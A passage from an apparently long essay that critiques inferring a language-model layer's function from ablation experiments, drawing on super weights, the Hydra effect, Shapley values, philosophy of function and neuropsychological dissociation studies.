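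Setting the super weight to zero also shifts probability towards very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B assigned 81.4 percent to "cold". Without the weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 percent. When the experimenters removed the weight but restored the large activation, mean accuracy recovered to about 50 percent, so the activation accounts for only part of the damage. (Its share may be even smaller. Two of the seven accuracies in that row of the paper's table equal the intact model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.)

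*House of Cards* (2024), which mainly examines Llama-3-8B, later traced the massive activations to the middle step of a feed-forward part. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the super-weight experiment in five models whose super-weight coordinates were known, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in every one, including a 3,663-fold rise in OLMo-1B. In five other models, they chose weights only by size and saw no measurable effect. They infer that the phenomenon is not universal, but they may have picked the wrong weights in those five, because the original method locates super weights by spikes in activations.

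They also tried training only the largest weights of OLMo-1B. Accuracy on science questions fell from about 61 percent to the 25 percent expected from guessing, whereas training 4,096 randomly chosen weights raised it to 64 percent. Although a single weight is very different from a layer, the result is a reason for caution about plans like Wietrzykowski's to train the most fragile layers the most.

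Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, split each feed-forward part into many small networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small set of these experts harms output badly, particularly in mathematical reasoning. Long calculations are probably among the first tasks to suffer from any general fault, since one wrong step spoils the answer, so this pattern alone does not justify calling them mathematics experts.

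### Small changes that later layers amplify

Researchers sometimes skip the ablation and estimate a layer's importance from how much it changes the residual stream. The usual measure is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving the layer:

$$1 - \frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+1}}{\lVert x_l \rVert \, \lVert x_{l+1} \rVert}$$

This score is zero if the layer doesn't change the vector's direction. It takes little compute, because one run of the model gives the score for every layer.

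Hinostroza and colleagues prove that this measure can fail completely. For any dataset without duplicate inputs and any small positive number ε, they construct a transformer that answers everything correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of exactly ε. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

The construction relies on later layers amplifying a small change. Suppose a layer receives the vector (10, 0) and adds 0.1 to the second entry for a "yes" or subtracts 0.1 for a "no". The cosine similarity between (10, 0) and (10, 0.1) is 0.99995, so the layer scores 0.00005. If the next layer multiplies the second entry by 1,000 and the output depends on its sign, that change determines every answer. The proof also requires the other layers to make large changes to entries that do not affect the answer, so that they score higher while contributing less.

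An existence proof does not show how often this happens in trained models. It happens in OLMo, where the cosine measure rates layer 16 as unimportant, but removing that layer lowered accuracy by 66 percent on average across ten datasets. Across the middle layers, the correlation between cosine scores and changes in accuracy had a magnitude of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo.

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the measure gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because a random order of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4 percent of cases and even a fairly good measure would rarely get the exact rank right. The researchers propose measuring the loss of accuracy directly, as the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears when the layer is removed. This avoids the problem with cosine similarity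 but makes the result depend again on the three ingredients of the ablation effect.

### The Hydra effect

Compensation can make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The prompts tested factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball).

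They first ran the intact model and recorded what each layer's attention and feed-forward parts added to the residual stream at the last token. Multiplying each contribution by the model's output matrix shows how much it directly raises or lowers the predicted token's logit (its raw score before softmax). This direct effect excludes any influence the part has through later layers.

Next they ablated the attention part of one layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, using 15 of them to average out noise. The direct effect of the ablated part fell to about zero. Then they measured the direct effects of all later components again and compared them with those in the intact run.

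For most prompts and layers, the total damage from an ablation was smaller than the lost direct effect, even though the ablation could also harm later layers. Ablating attention in layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of attention in layer 20 but hardly changed that of attention in other layers. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

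Several late feed-forward parts also offset some of the damage. In the intact model they lowered the logit of the predicted token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. This differs from having a backup, because these parts did not take over the removed layer's work.

Across 1,209 prompts, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit in the middle layers. At that rate, a component that directly added 1.0 to the right answer's logit would show an ablation effect of only about 0.3. Compensation matched the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 percent of the variance in how the later components changed. Ablating early layers did a lot of damage even though they had almost no direct effect, because they act through the layers that follow.

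Researchers had suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be a necessary cause. *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether layer 20 replaces the information that layer 18 would have supplied to later layers or only restores the final logit.

### What later work found about self-repair

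*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested whether compensation also occurs on ordinary text and with smaller ablations. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of single attention heads in several models, using a million tokens of training text for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If an ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

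Self-repair occurred in many late heads across model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. An average ablation effect does not show this variation.

Normalisation produces part of the repair without any other component taking over. Before computing its predictions, a transformer normalises the final vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector slightly smaller, so the division scales up everything that is left. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the head supplied 0.5 of it. If the vector shrinks by 2 percent, the remaining 14.5 becomes 14.5/0.98, or about 14.8. The logit falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5, and this rescaling produces all of the repair in the example above. Rushing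 and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30 percent of self-repair in practice.

Another part of self-repair comes from weaker suppression. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already predicted. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task to these two heads, which have less to suppress once the earlier heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar process in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text were removed one by one, suppression fell almost to zero and the response of backup heads grew.

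We probably know only some of the components that compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* points out that the usual measurement becomes less reliable further from the model's output and that every compensating component found so far is in a late layer. An early layer such as layer 1 of SmolLM2 could have backups that nobody has looked for with a suitable method.

### Removing components together

In the simplest case of a hidden backup, a model has two components, either of which is enough for a task. Removing one does no harm because the other still works. Someone who tested them one at a time would call both redundant and might prune both, and the model would then fail at the task every time.

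*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this into a search method. It measures each component's ablation effect twice, once with a chosen primary set of components present and once with that set removed, and ranks components by how much the effect grows. Removing B has no effect while A is present but a large effect once A is gone, so B ranks at the top. Removing an irrelevant component has little effect either time. The researcher has to know the primary set beforehand, which makes the method less useful for a layer whose function is still unknown.

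In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) grouped the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small using only the model's weights, by how well the directions one head writes to match the directions another reads from. One group of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next.

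To test the group of 30 heads, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured how much lower the loss was on the copy. Fixing the five induction heads at their average output removed 60.8 percent of this advantage. Fixing all 30 heads removed 94.7 percent, while fixing random sets of 30 heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9 percent. Ablating any one of the other 25 heads has almost no effect. Wang describes these heads as redundant machinery, but some could instead supply information that the remaining copying depends on. Ablating all 25 while keeping the five would help distinguish these possibilities.

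Removing several components together can also confirm that they are dispensable. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses eight of 64 experts per layer for each token. They removed up to seven of the eight at 500 token positions. In the five layers they tested between 0 and 9, the mean loss rose by less than 0.083 nats even with seven experts removed. In layer 15, the last, it rose by 0.155 nats with two removed and 0.431 with seven.

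In this model and two others, common statistics such as how often the model uses an expert did not predict which expert mattered more for a token. Engmann and colleagues argue that pruning by such statistics works anyway because removing almost any expert is harmless in the early layers. Most active experts in those layers can fairly be called dispensable on average, at least while the rest of the model is intact. The team removed experts from one layer at a time, so another layer might have compensated.

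### Averaging over combinations

Testing every combination of components would reveal all backups, and Shapley values summarise such a test in one number per component. They come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. If $v(S)$ is the model's performance with only the components in set *S* present, the Shapley value of component *i* among a set *N* of *n* components is

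$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the improvement from adding component *i* to a set. The fraction weights the sets so that $\phi_i$ is the average improvement over all orders of adding the components.

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, applied this to Llama 3 and Mixtral models, treating each attention part and each feed-forward part as a player. A model with 32 layers has 64 such parts and 2⁶⁴ combinations of them, which is too many to test, so they removed only runs of up to four neighbouring parts. This takes about 250 tests.

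Three parts near the input of each model had much higher importance values than the rest. In Llama 3 8B, these "cornerstone layers" were the attention and feed-forward parts of layer 0 and the feed-forward part of layer 1. The top three made up 29 percent of the total importance in that model and about 37 percent in the two larger ones. Removing a single cornerstone part from Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy by an average of 29.3 percent over six tasks, compared with 1.6 percent for other parts.

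The sampling could miss the kind of backup that McGrath and colleagues found. The attention parts of layers 18 and 20 have three other parts between them, so removing both would mean removing five parts in a row. Zhang and colleagues assume that distant parts interact weakly and acknowledge that their sampling may introduce bias.

The idea that cornerstone layers process the initial embeddings into a foundation for later layers has been proposed only as a hypothesis. Most known super weights are also in the feed-forward parts of early layers, so some cornerstone layers might owe part of their score to a single essential constant. Fixing the largest activations at their averages while removing the rest of the layer's contribution would test this.

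We could not tell a component's role even from exact Shapley values. An example with two components shows this, where success scores 1 and failure scores 0.

| How A and B work together | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Loss from removing A alone | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| The task needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each does half the work | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

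A's value is the average of what it adds to an empty model and what it adds to B, which is (1 + 0)/2 in the top row and (0 + 1)/2 in the next. This average includes the contribution of a hidden backup, which single ablation misses. But averaging loses the distinction between a backup, an indispensable partner and an independent contributor, and none of the columns shows what A computes.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates Shapley values for the attention heads of TinyLlama on 500 school-level arithmetic problems and finds the most important heads in layers 8 to 16 of 22. It calls this consistent with middle layers performing "complex compositional reasoning". But heads that only copied the numbers to where later layers use them could receive equally high values.

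## The difference between being necessary and having a function

Someone who names a layer after an ablation experiment usually reasons in three steps:

1. Removing layer *L* ruins task *T*.
2. So *T* needs *L*.
3. So *L* performs *T*, or at least the central step of *T*.

The first line reports a measurement. The second is a claim of necessity, which is fair if the damage comes from losing *L*'s contribution and not from off-distribution input to later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives the usual definition that a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when we remove the component. This definition does not specify what the component does when it is present. The third line is a claim about what *L* does, so it does not follow from the second, however clean the experiment.

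A toy model shows how the inference can fail. The model adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, using three layers that act on a running value, which starts at 0. Layer 1 always writes 10. Layer 2 multiplies the running value by (*a* + *b*), and layer 3 divides it by 10. For 3 + 4, the value goes from 0 to 10, then to 70 and finally to 7. Skipping a layer leaves the running value unchanged.

| Layer skipped | Answer to 3 + 4 | Answer to 20 + 5 | Squared error for 3 + 4 |
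|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 25 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 36 |
| Layer 3 | 70 | 250 | 3,969 |

The model needs all three layers, but only layer 2 adds. Layer 1 writes 10 whatever *a* and *b* are, so it carries no information about either number. Without layer 1, however, the model answers 0 to every sum, which looks like a complete loss of the ability to add. Skipping layer 2 causes the least damage, so a ranking by ablation sensitivity would put the layer that adds last and the layer that divides by ten first.

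The toy example shows that the inference can fail, but not that it often does. Something similar happens in trained models, where a super weight helps produce a large, nearly constant value that later layers depend on. Supplying a constant is only one way for a layer to be necessary without doing the central step. A layer could also just pass on information that a later layer needs. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (2019) points out a similar possibility in neuroscience, where a damaged brain region may lie upstream of the region that performs the computation.

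*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this kind of objection to two attempts to find a language centre inside language models. One team had found that setting certain weights to zero harmed the models' abilities in many languages, and called those weights a "core linguistic region". But zeroing a weight can do harm unrelated to its importance, and the team had not checked whether the damage was specific to language, so the region might have been crucial to the models' abilities in general. Another team had identified "language network" neurons, and the paper argues that ablating a few outlier neurons could explain those results.

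### What counts as a function

One older theory treats necessity and function as almost the same thing. The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that a statement about function asserts a necessary condition, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*. On this view, "The heart has the function of pumping blood" means that, in vertebrates with the usual anatomy and environment, blood circulates only if there is a heart.

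Critics objected that an artificial heart can also pump blood, so a natural one is not necessary. Nagel replied that the theory was about actual living systems, but some actual living people have artificial hearts. Similarly, most people can live with one kidney, so neither is necessary on its own, but both filter blood. The Hydra effect creates the same situation in language models, where a component can do useful work that others would partly take over if it were removed.

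Even Nagel's theory would not justify most functional labels. He says the function of a part is to enable the whole system to carry out some process. Layer 1 enables the toy model to add, so "needed for addition" would be an accurate label, but "adder" would not.

Robert Cummins's *Functional analysis* (1975) introduced the idea that a function is a contribution to some capacity of a larger system. Cummins explains the larger capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the parts. Relative to that analysis, a part's function is to do φ if it can do φ in the system and its doing φ helps explain the larger capacity. In the toy example, the larger capacity is addition. The analysis has three steps, and layer 1's function is to supply a number for layer 2 to multiply. An ablation experiment might lead us to give layer 1 a different function.

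On this account, to assign a function to a layer, we must first break the model's ability down into steps and then show which parts of the model carry out each step. Wietrzykowski does neither for SmolLM2-135M. The paper names no steps of reasoning, so it cannot assign one to layer 11.

Cummins also thought that a functional explanation is worth giving only if the capacities of the parts are simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind. The "critical reasoning core" in SmolLM2 fails this test. If a model can reason because four of its layers reason, we still have to explain how those layers do it.

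The usual objection to Cummins's account is that it counts too many things as functions. Hearts make a thumping noise that helps doctors, and dirt stuck in a pipe can act as a one-way valve, but few people would call these functions. Cummins accepted that a heart functions as a noise maker relative to the capacity to make sounds, and held that our interests decide which capacity to explain. This seems right for language models. The same layer could contribute one thing to translation and another to arithmetic, so a label should state the capacity as well as the operation.

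The main rivals are selected-effect accounts, which define functions by their history. For Ruth Millikan, the proper function of an organ is roughly what its ancestors did that helped them to proliferate. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they thumped, so pumping is their function and thumping is a side effect, a distinction Cummins refused to draw. Pumping is still the proper function of a malformed heart that can't pump.

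Layers have no ancestors, but training is a rough parallel to natural selection because it repeatedly changes the weights in directions that lower the loss. On a selected-effect account, a layer's function would then be whatever it did during training that helped lower the loss. Suppose training shaped a layer to match brackets in computer code, and the layer also happens to help with rhyme in a model that people now use only for poetry. Its function would be matching brackets on the selected-effect account, but helping with rhyme on Cummins's. An ablation experiment on the finished model could not establish the selected-effect function, because that would require evidence from training, such as saved copies of the model from different stages.

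Cummins's account suits most ablation studies better, because people who prune, edit or monitor a model need to know what its layers do now.

### Power switches and tuning dials

Ablation can show that a layer is a cause, but it does not identify the layer's function. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe the philosopher James Woodward's view that causal relationships are best understood through interventions. On this view, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. All three layers of the toy model pass this test.

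Woodward also distinguishes causes by how specific they are. A radio's power switch and its tuning dial both affect what we hear, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial has many positions that bring in different stations. The position of the dial explains why the radio is playing the news and not a concert. The switch is an enabling condition, since we would hear nothing with it off.

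In the toy example, layer 2 resembles the dial and layer 1 resembles the switch. Suppose that *a* and *b* are digits from 0 to 9. The factor in layer 2 is their sum, which can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and each gives a different answer. Layer 1 always produces the same output. If all 100 pairs of digits are equally likely, the sum carries about 4.03 bits of information and the output of layer 1 carries none.

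Layer 1 is like a switch only because its output never varies when the model runs normally. If an experimenter made it write 20, every answer would double, and by choosing other values the experimenter could make the model give any answer to 3 + 4. To find out what a layer contributes, we therefore have to observe how its output differs between inputs as well as what happens when we interfere with it.

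An ordinary ablation experiment compares only two conditions, the layer working normally and the layer ablated, so it treats every layer as a power switch. (*Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes this precise by representing an ablation study with a single two-valued variable between input and output.)

Millière and Buckner list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for a pattern of activations to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, influence behaviour in a task-relevant way, and be able to misrepresent it. The constant 10 meets only the second condition. A parser has to meet all three, because it must respond to the structure of a particular sentence and can misread it.

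### Gregory's howling radio

In an interview for Web of Stories, the psychologist Richard Gregory made a different argument against inferring function from damage. Removing a part from a radio may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the part's function was to suppress howling. Gregory first made this argument at an early meeting on what later became artificial intelligence, against neurologists who assumed that a brain area had been preventing whatever symptom appeared after its removal.

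Gregory's reason was that removing a part leaves a different system. The remaining parts are the same, but each works differently because its surroundings have changed. The new system produces the howl, which may have no counterpart in the intact radio.

Some radios contain components that prevent feedback, so if a radio howls after a part is removed, that part may have been a suppressor. The howl could also have other causes, and we would need to know the circuit to choose between them.

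A badly damaged language model may predict "the" after almost any text, but this does not mean that the missing part's function was to suppress "the". Because the word is so common, it is a good guess for any model that has lost most of its information about the context.

Experiments on zebra finches, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), support Gregory's point. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once. But when researchers permanently destroy the region, the birds sing badly for a while and then recover. The immediate effect of silencing seems to come from disturbing the circuits downstream, so it does not isolate what the region itself does.

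In most ablation experiments on language models, researchers suddenly disable a layer and test the model before its other layers can adapt. Retraining the model after the ablation would show whether it can learn to do without the layer. But a recovery would be hard to interpret, because the lost layer may have supplied only a constant that the other layers had adapted to, or the other layers may have learned to perform its function.

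Gregory accepted that different parts of the brain do broadly different things, such as vision, memory and planning, but objected to working out what each part does by removing it.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of brain research to a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and early Atari games consoles. They removed each of the simulated chip's 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

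Removing any one of 1,565 transistors (45 percent) made no difference. Removing any one of another 1,560 (44 percent) kept every game from starting, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only some of the games.

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as those involved in adding binary digits, and none of them is specialised for a game. A game presumably fails when it relies on an operation that the missing transistor supported. The pattern of failures thus depends on which games the experimenters chose, and Jonas and Kording doubt that it would generalise to other games.

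The 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect may still be useful. The test was only whether a game would start, so some of them might matter later in the same game or in a program that uses other instructions. Similarly, layers that look "redundant" on ten sentences might matter on others.

Jonas and Kording suggest that damaging a transistor might have revealed more about what it does if the processor had repeated the same mathematical operation at every step. The equivalent for a language model would be to test it on tasks that differ in a single operation, instead of averaging results over ordinary text, which requires many operations at once.

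A layer of SmolLM2-135M has about 3.5 million weights, so it is more like a large section of a chip than a single transistor. Jonas and Kording concede that removing larger pieces, such as a console's entire graphics chip, might show a rough division of labour. We may therefore learn more from removing layers than from removing transistors. But a component with millions of weights can also do many things at once, so one word is less likely to describe them.

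The paper also offers a demanding standard for understanding a part. We should be able to describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough to replace the part with an artificial one. We can meet this standard for layer 1 of the toy by writing the number 10, but nobody could build a replacement for layer 11 from the label "model brain".

### Parallel parts and parts in series

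The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz defended lesion studies against Gregory's criticism. Webster argued in 1973 that lesion studies help when a system works in parallel but not when it works in series.

A translation office might have one translator for French and another for German. If the French translator leaves, only the French translations stop, and we can correctly infer what that person did. In another office, one person might translate every text, a second edit it and a third type it. If any of them leaves, no finished texts come out, and the loss of output alone does not show who did what.

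The toy model's layers work in series, each acting on the result of the one before, so the damage was a poor guide to where the adding happens. A transformer is only partly serial because every residual connection lets information bypass a layer.

If the layers were linear, a model with 30 of them would have 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) paths from input to output. Half of the paths would pass through layer 11, and exactly one would pass through all 30 layers, so the stack would be both serial and parallel.

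A layer can affect the prediction directly, in parallel with other layers, or serially, by changing what later layers do. The last layer has no later layers to influence, so its effect is mostly parallel. In SmolLM2-135M, 28 layers come after layer 1 and 18 come after layer 11.

If Webster was right, ablation should be a better guide to function near the output than near the input. The results from the Chinchilla model fit this expectation, since ablating its early layers did a lot of damage even though they had almost no direct effect on the prediction. Labeling a layer an "input parser" based on ablation alone is especially risky because damage tends to be greatest near the input and is also hardest to interpret there.

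Part of the problem remains even with parallel organisation. We could identify the French translator only because we looked at French and German separately. A single score for total output would have fallen by half whichever translator had left. Researchers who want to use the parallel aspect of a transformer's organisation need to measure performance on several tasks, ideally looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms one task and damage to another part harms a different one.

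### Whether a name can serve as a hypothesis

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for "wishful mnemonics". Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), quotes his main example, a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott thought the programmer was "merely begging the question" and would mislead himself and many others. He recommended calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

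*Truly Part of You*, on the Read the Sequences site, gives another of McDermott's examples. If a program stores the statement "happiness is a state of mind", we can rename "state of mind" to G1073 and the program will work exactly as before. All it contains then is the statement that happiness is a G1073, though under the original name it may have seemed to contain some knowledge about happiness.

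We can do the same with SmolLM2 by calling its layer 11 G0034. It is still true that replacing G0034's weights with an average did more damage than doing so to any other tested layer, and that the model recovered slowly when noise damaged G0034. But nothing in these results suggests that G0034 reasons. By contrast, renaming layer 1 of Llama2-7B would not weaken Busigin and Pinter's claim that it helps to combine word-pieces into whole words, because that claim describes an operation.

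Mitchell adds that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test. This is a second way that a layer can get a wishful name. If removing a layer lowers the score on a benchmark with "reasoning" in its title, someone might call that layer a reasoning layer, even though the benchmark's questions might depend just as much on vocabulary or on following the answer format.

One can reasonably defend a label as only a working hypothesis. Names are easier to remember than numbers, and a guess about what a layer does can suggest experiments nobody would otherwise think of. McDermott proposed trying meaningless symbols in key places as a test, which allows descriptive names elsewhere.

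*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) shows how to use labels more cautiously. The researchers restored one component at a time in a model running on an altered prompt and measured how much this recovered each of two target predictions, averaged over 100 cases. They gave no role to components with effects below 1 percent. They describe the roles they did assign as "causal functional biases" rather than a strict division of the network into modules.

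Whether the defence works depends on how researchers use the name. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and using it to make predictions, including which later quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay about the same. In the toy example, if layer 1 adds, its output should depend on *a* and *b*. Running the model on 3 + 4 and on 20 + 5 would refute that hypothesis, because layer 1 writes 10 both times.

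The "reasoning core" of SmolLM2 could become a hypothesis of this kind. One prediction would be that mild damage to layers 8 to 11 harms performance on multi-step problems more than on simple recall, and that equally mild damage to the next four layers does not.

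## What it shows when removal harms some tasks more than others

Suppose mild damage to layers 8 to 11 of SmolLM2-135M harmed multi-step problems more than simple recall. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking, call this pattern a single dissociation. It would be better evidence for a "reasoning core" than a rise in average perplexity, but it can also occur without any specialisation. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who walks normally but can't run. Walking uses the knee too, but running puts more strain on it.

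A double dissociation combines two opposite single dissociations, caused by damage in different places. Some invented scores show why this is stronger evidence.

| Layer removed | Arithmetic | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| P | 30% | 80% |
| Q | 80% | 30% |
| R | 20% | 10% |

If we had removed only layer P, we could explain the scores by saying that arithmetic is harder than trivia. The results of removing layer Q rule this out. Suppose both tasks used a single resource and differed only in how much they needed. Having more of it would never lower either score, so whichever removal left more of it would give scores at least as high on both tasks. But the model does better at trivia with P removed than with Q removed, and better at arithmetic with Q removed than with P removed.

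Removing layer R may simply do more damage than removing layer P, since it gives lower scores on both tasks. That could explain why the model is better at trivia than at arithmetic without P but better at arithmetic without R, a pattern that might also look like a double dissociation. Trivia scores would only have to fall less than arithmetic scores under moderate damage, then fall faster as the damage increased. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), calls such patterns resource artefacts and warns against inferring separate modules from them.

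### Double dissociation without modules

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) objected that even a real double dissociation does not prove that a system has a separate module for each task. His example was a neural network trained to read 40 words aloud by going from spelling to meaning and then to sound. "Clean-up" units, connected in a loop with the units for meaning, helped it settle on the right meaning. Cutting connections that led from spelling to meaning mainly impaired reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired reading of concrete words.

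Two patients show the same contrast. One could read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while the other could read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. The network had no separate modules for the two kinds of word, so this contrast does not establish that the brain has them. The network represented concrete words with more features of meaning, so they made more use of the clean-up loop, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections.

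Malharin and colleagues made 100 damaged versions of a simpler network at each of eight levels of damage by randomly removing connections between spelling and meaning. Most versions became worse at abstract words, but at every level some became worse at concrete words. Damage to a single place could therefore produce either half of a double dissociation, depending on which connections were removed. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* similarly attributes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism to the tails of a bell curve. Anyone who tests dozens of layers and picks the two with the most extreme results should therefore test those two again on new questions.

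Bullinaria replies that the disagreement with Plaut is partly about the word "module", since the two places in Plaut's network do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. He also attributes some published double dissociations to the small size of the networks, where a single unit could dominate the output. In his own simulations, the double dissociations became single ones as the networks grew. But even a model with millions of weights in each layer can depend heavily on one small part, as the super weight in Llama-7B shows.

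I think a double dissociation shows that two parts of a model contribute differently to two tasks, but not that either part is dedicated to one of them.

### Mathematics and trivia in Qwen and Llama

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, found a large single dissociation between layers in two language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero and tested the models on 1,000 math problems from GSM8K, 500 from MATH500 and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

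Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, lowered accuracy in mathematics by 60 to 80 percent. On trivia, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent, and no layer stood out. These figures presumably leave out the earliest layers, because removing layer 1 from Qwen or either of the first two layers from Llama made the models incoherent. The critical layers were largely the same across four versions of each model, one with only its original training and three with different further training. Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers.

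Sampling error can't explain such large drops, since the standard error for 1,000 questions is at most 1.6 percentage points. But the study found no layer whose removal harmed trivia more than mathematics, so trivia could depend on the same layers as mathematics and be less sensitive to damage.

A layer could look critical for mathematics even if removing it harmed every kind of step equally, because errors accumulate over the steps of a problem. Suppose a trivia answer takes one step, a mathematics problem takes ten, and the intact model gets each step right 99 percent of the time. It will then answer 99 percent of the trivia questions and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, of the mathematics problems correctly. If removing the layer lowers the success rate per step to 90 percent, accuracy falls to 90 percent on trivia and 35 percent on mathematics.

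The instructions and scoring may have widened the gap. Nepal and colleagues told Qwen to reason step by step on mathematics but to answer trivia "directly and concisely". They counted a trivia answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response, but a mathematics answer only if the final result was correct.

Removing layers can harm individual calculations as well as cause errors to accumulate. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, used 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy, which accumulating errors can't explain.

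It is less clear that removing a layer harms reasoning. One problem quoted by Nepal and colleagues asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen still planned the solution correctly and found that Joy reads 0.4 pages per minute, but it calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also had a sensible plan but calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. Two examples are not much evidence, but the errors in both were in the arithmetic rather than the plan.

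Shrestha and colleagues report that removing layer 23 from Qwen also led to many more unmatched brackets in the code the model wrote. The label "mathematical reasoning layer" therefore seems too broad, since some of the reasoning survives without the layer, and also too narrow, since the layer matters for writing code.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

How important a layer seems also depends on how a test collects answers. In likelihood scoring, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. In generation, the model writes its answer one token at a time.

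*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on MMLU, a large set of four-choice questions on many subjects, by removing one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With likelihood scoring, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much, but with generation, removing middle or later layers also lowered scores substantially.

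They give more exact figures for other tests:

| Test | Model | Scoring | Largest drops, in percentage points | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 30 or 50, depending on the measure | Early |
| Finding the value stored under a given key | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Up to 80 | First few |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 6 or 8, depending on the measure | Early, with some effect in the middle |
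| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | Generation | 60 or more | Early and middle |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Generation | More than 50 | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 |

In Llama, the largest drop was about 8 points when the model chose answers to mathematics problems (MathQA) and at least 60 when it wrote the answers itself. This comparison is suggestive, but the problems were different, and the intact model may not have scored far enough above guessing on MathQA to lose much. The MMLU comparison is fairer because it uses the same questions.

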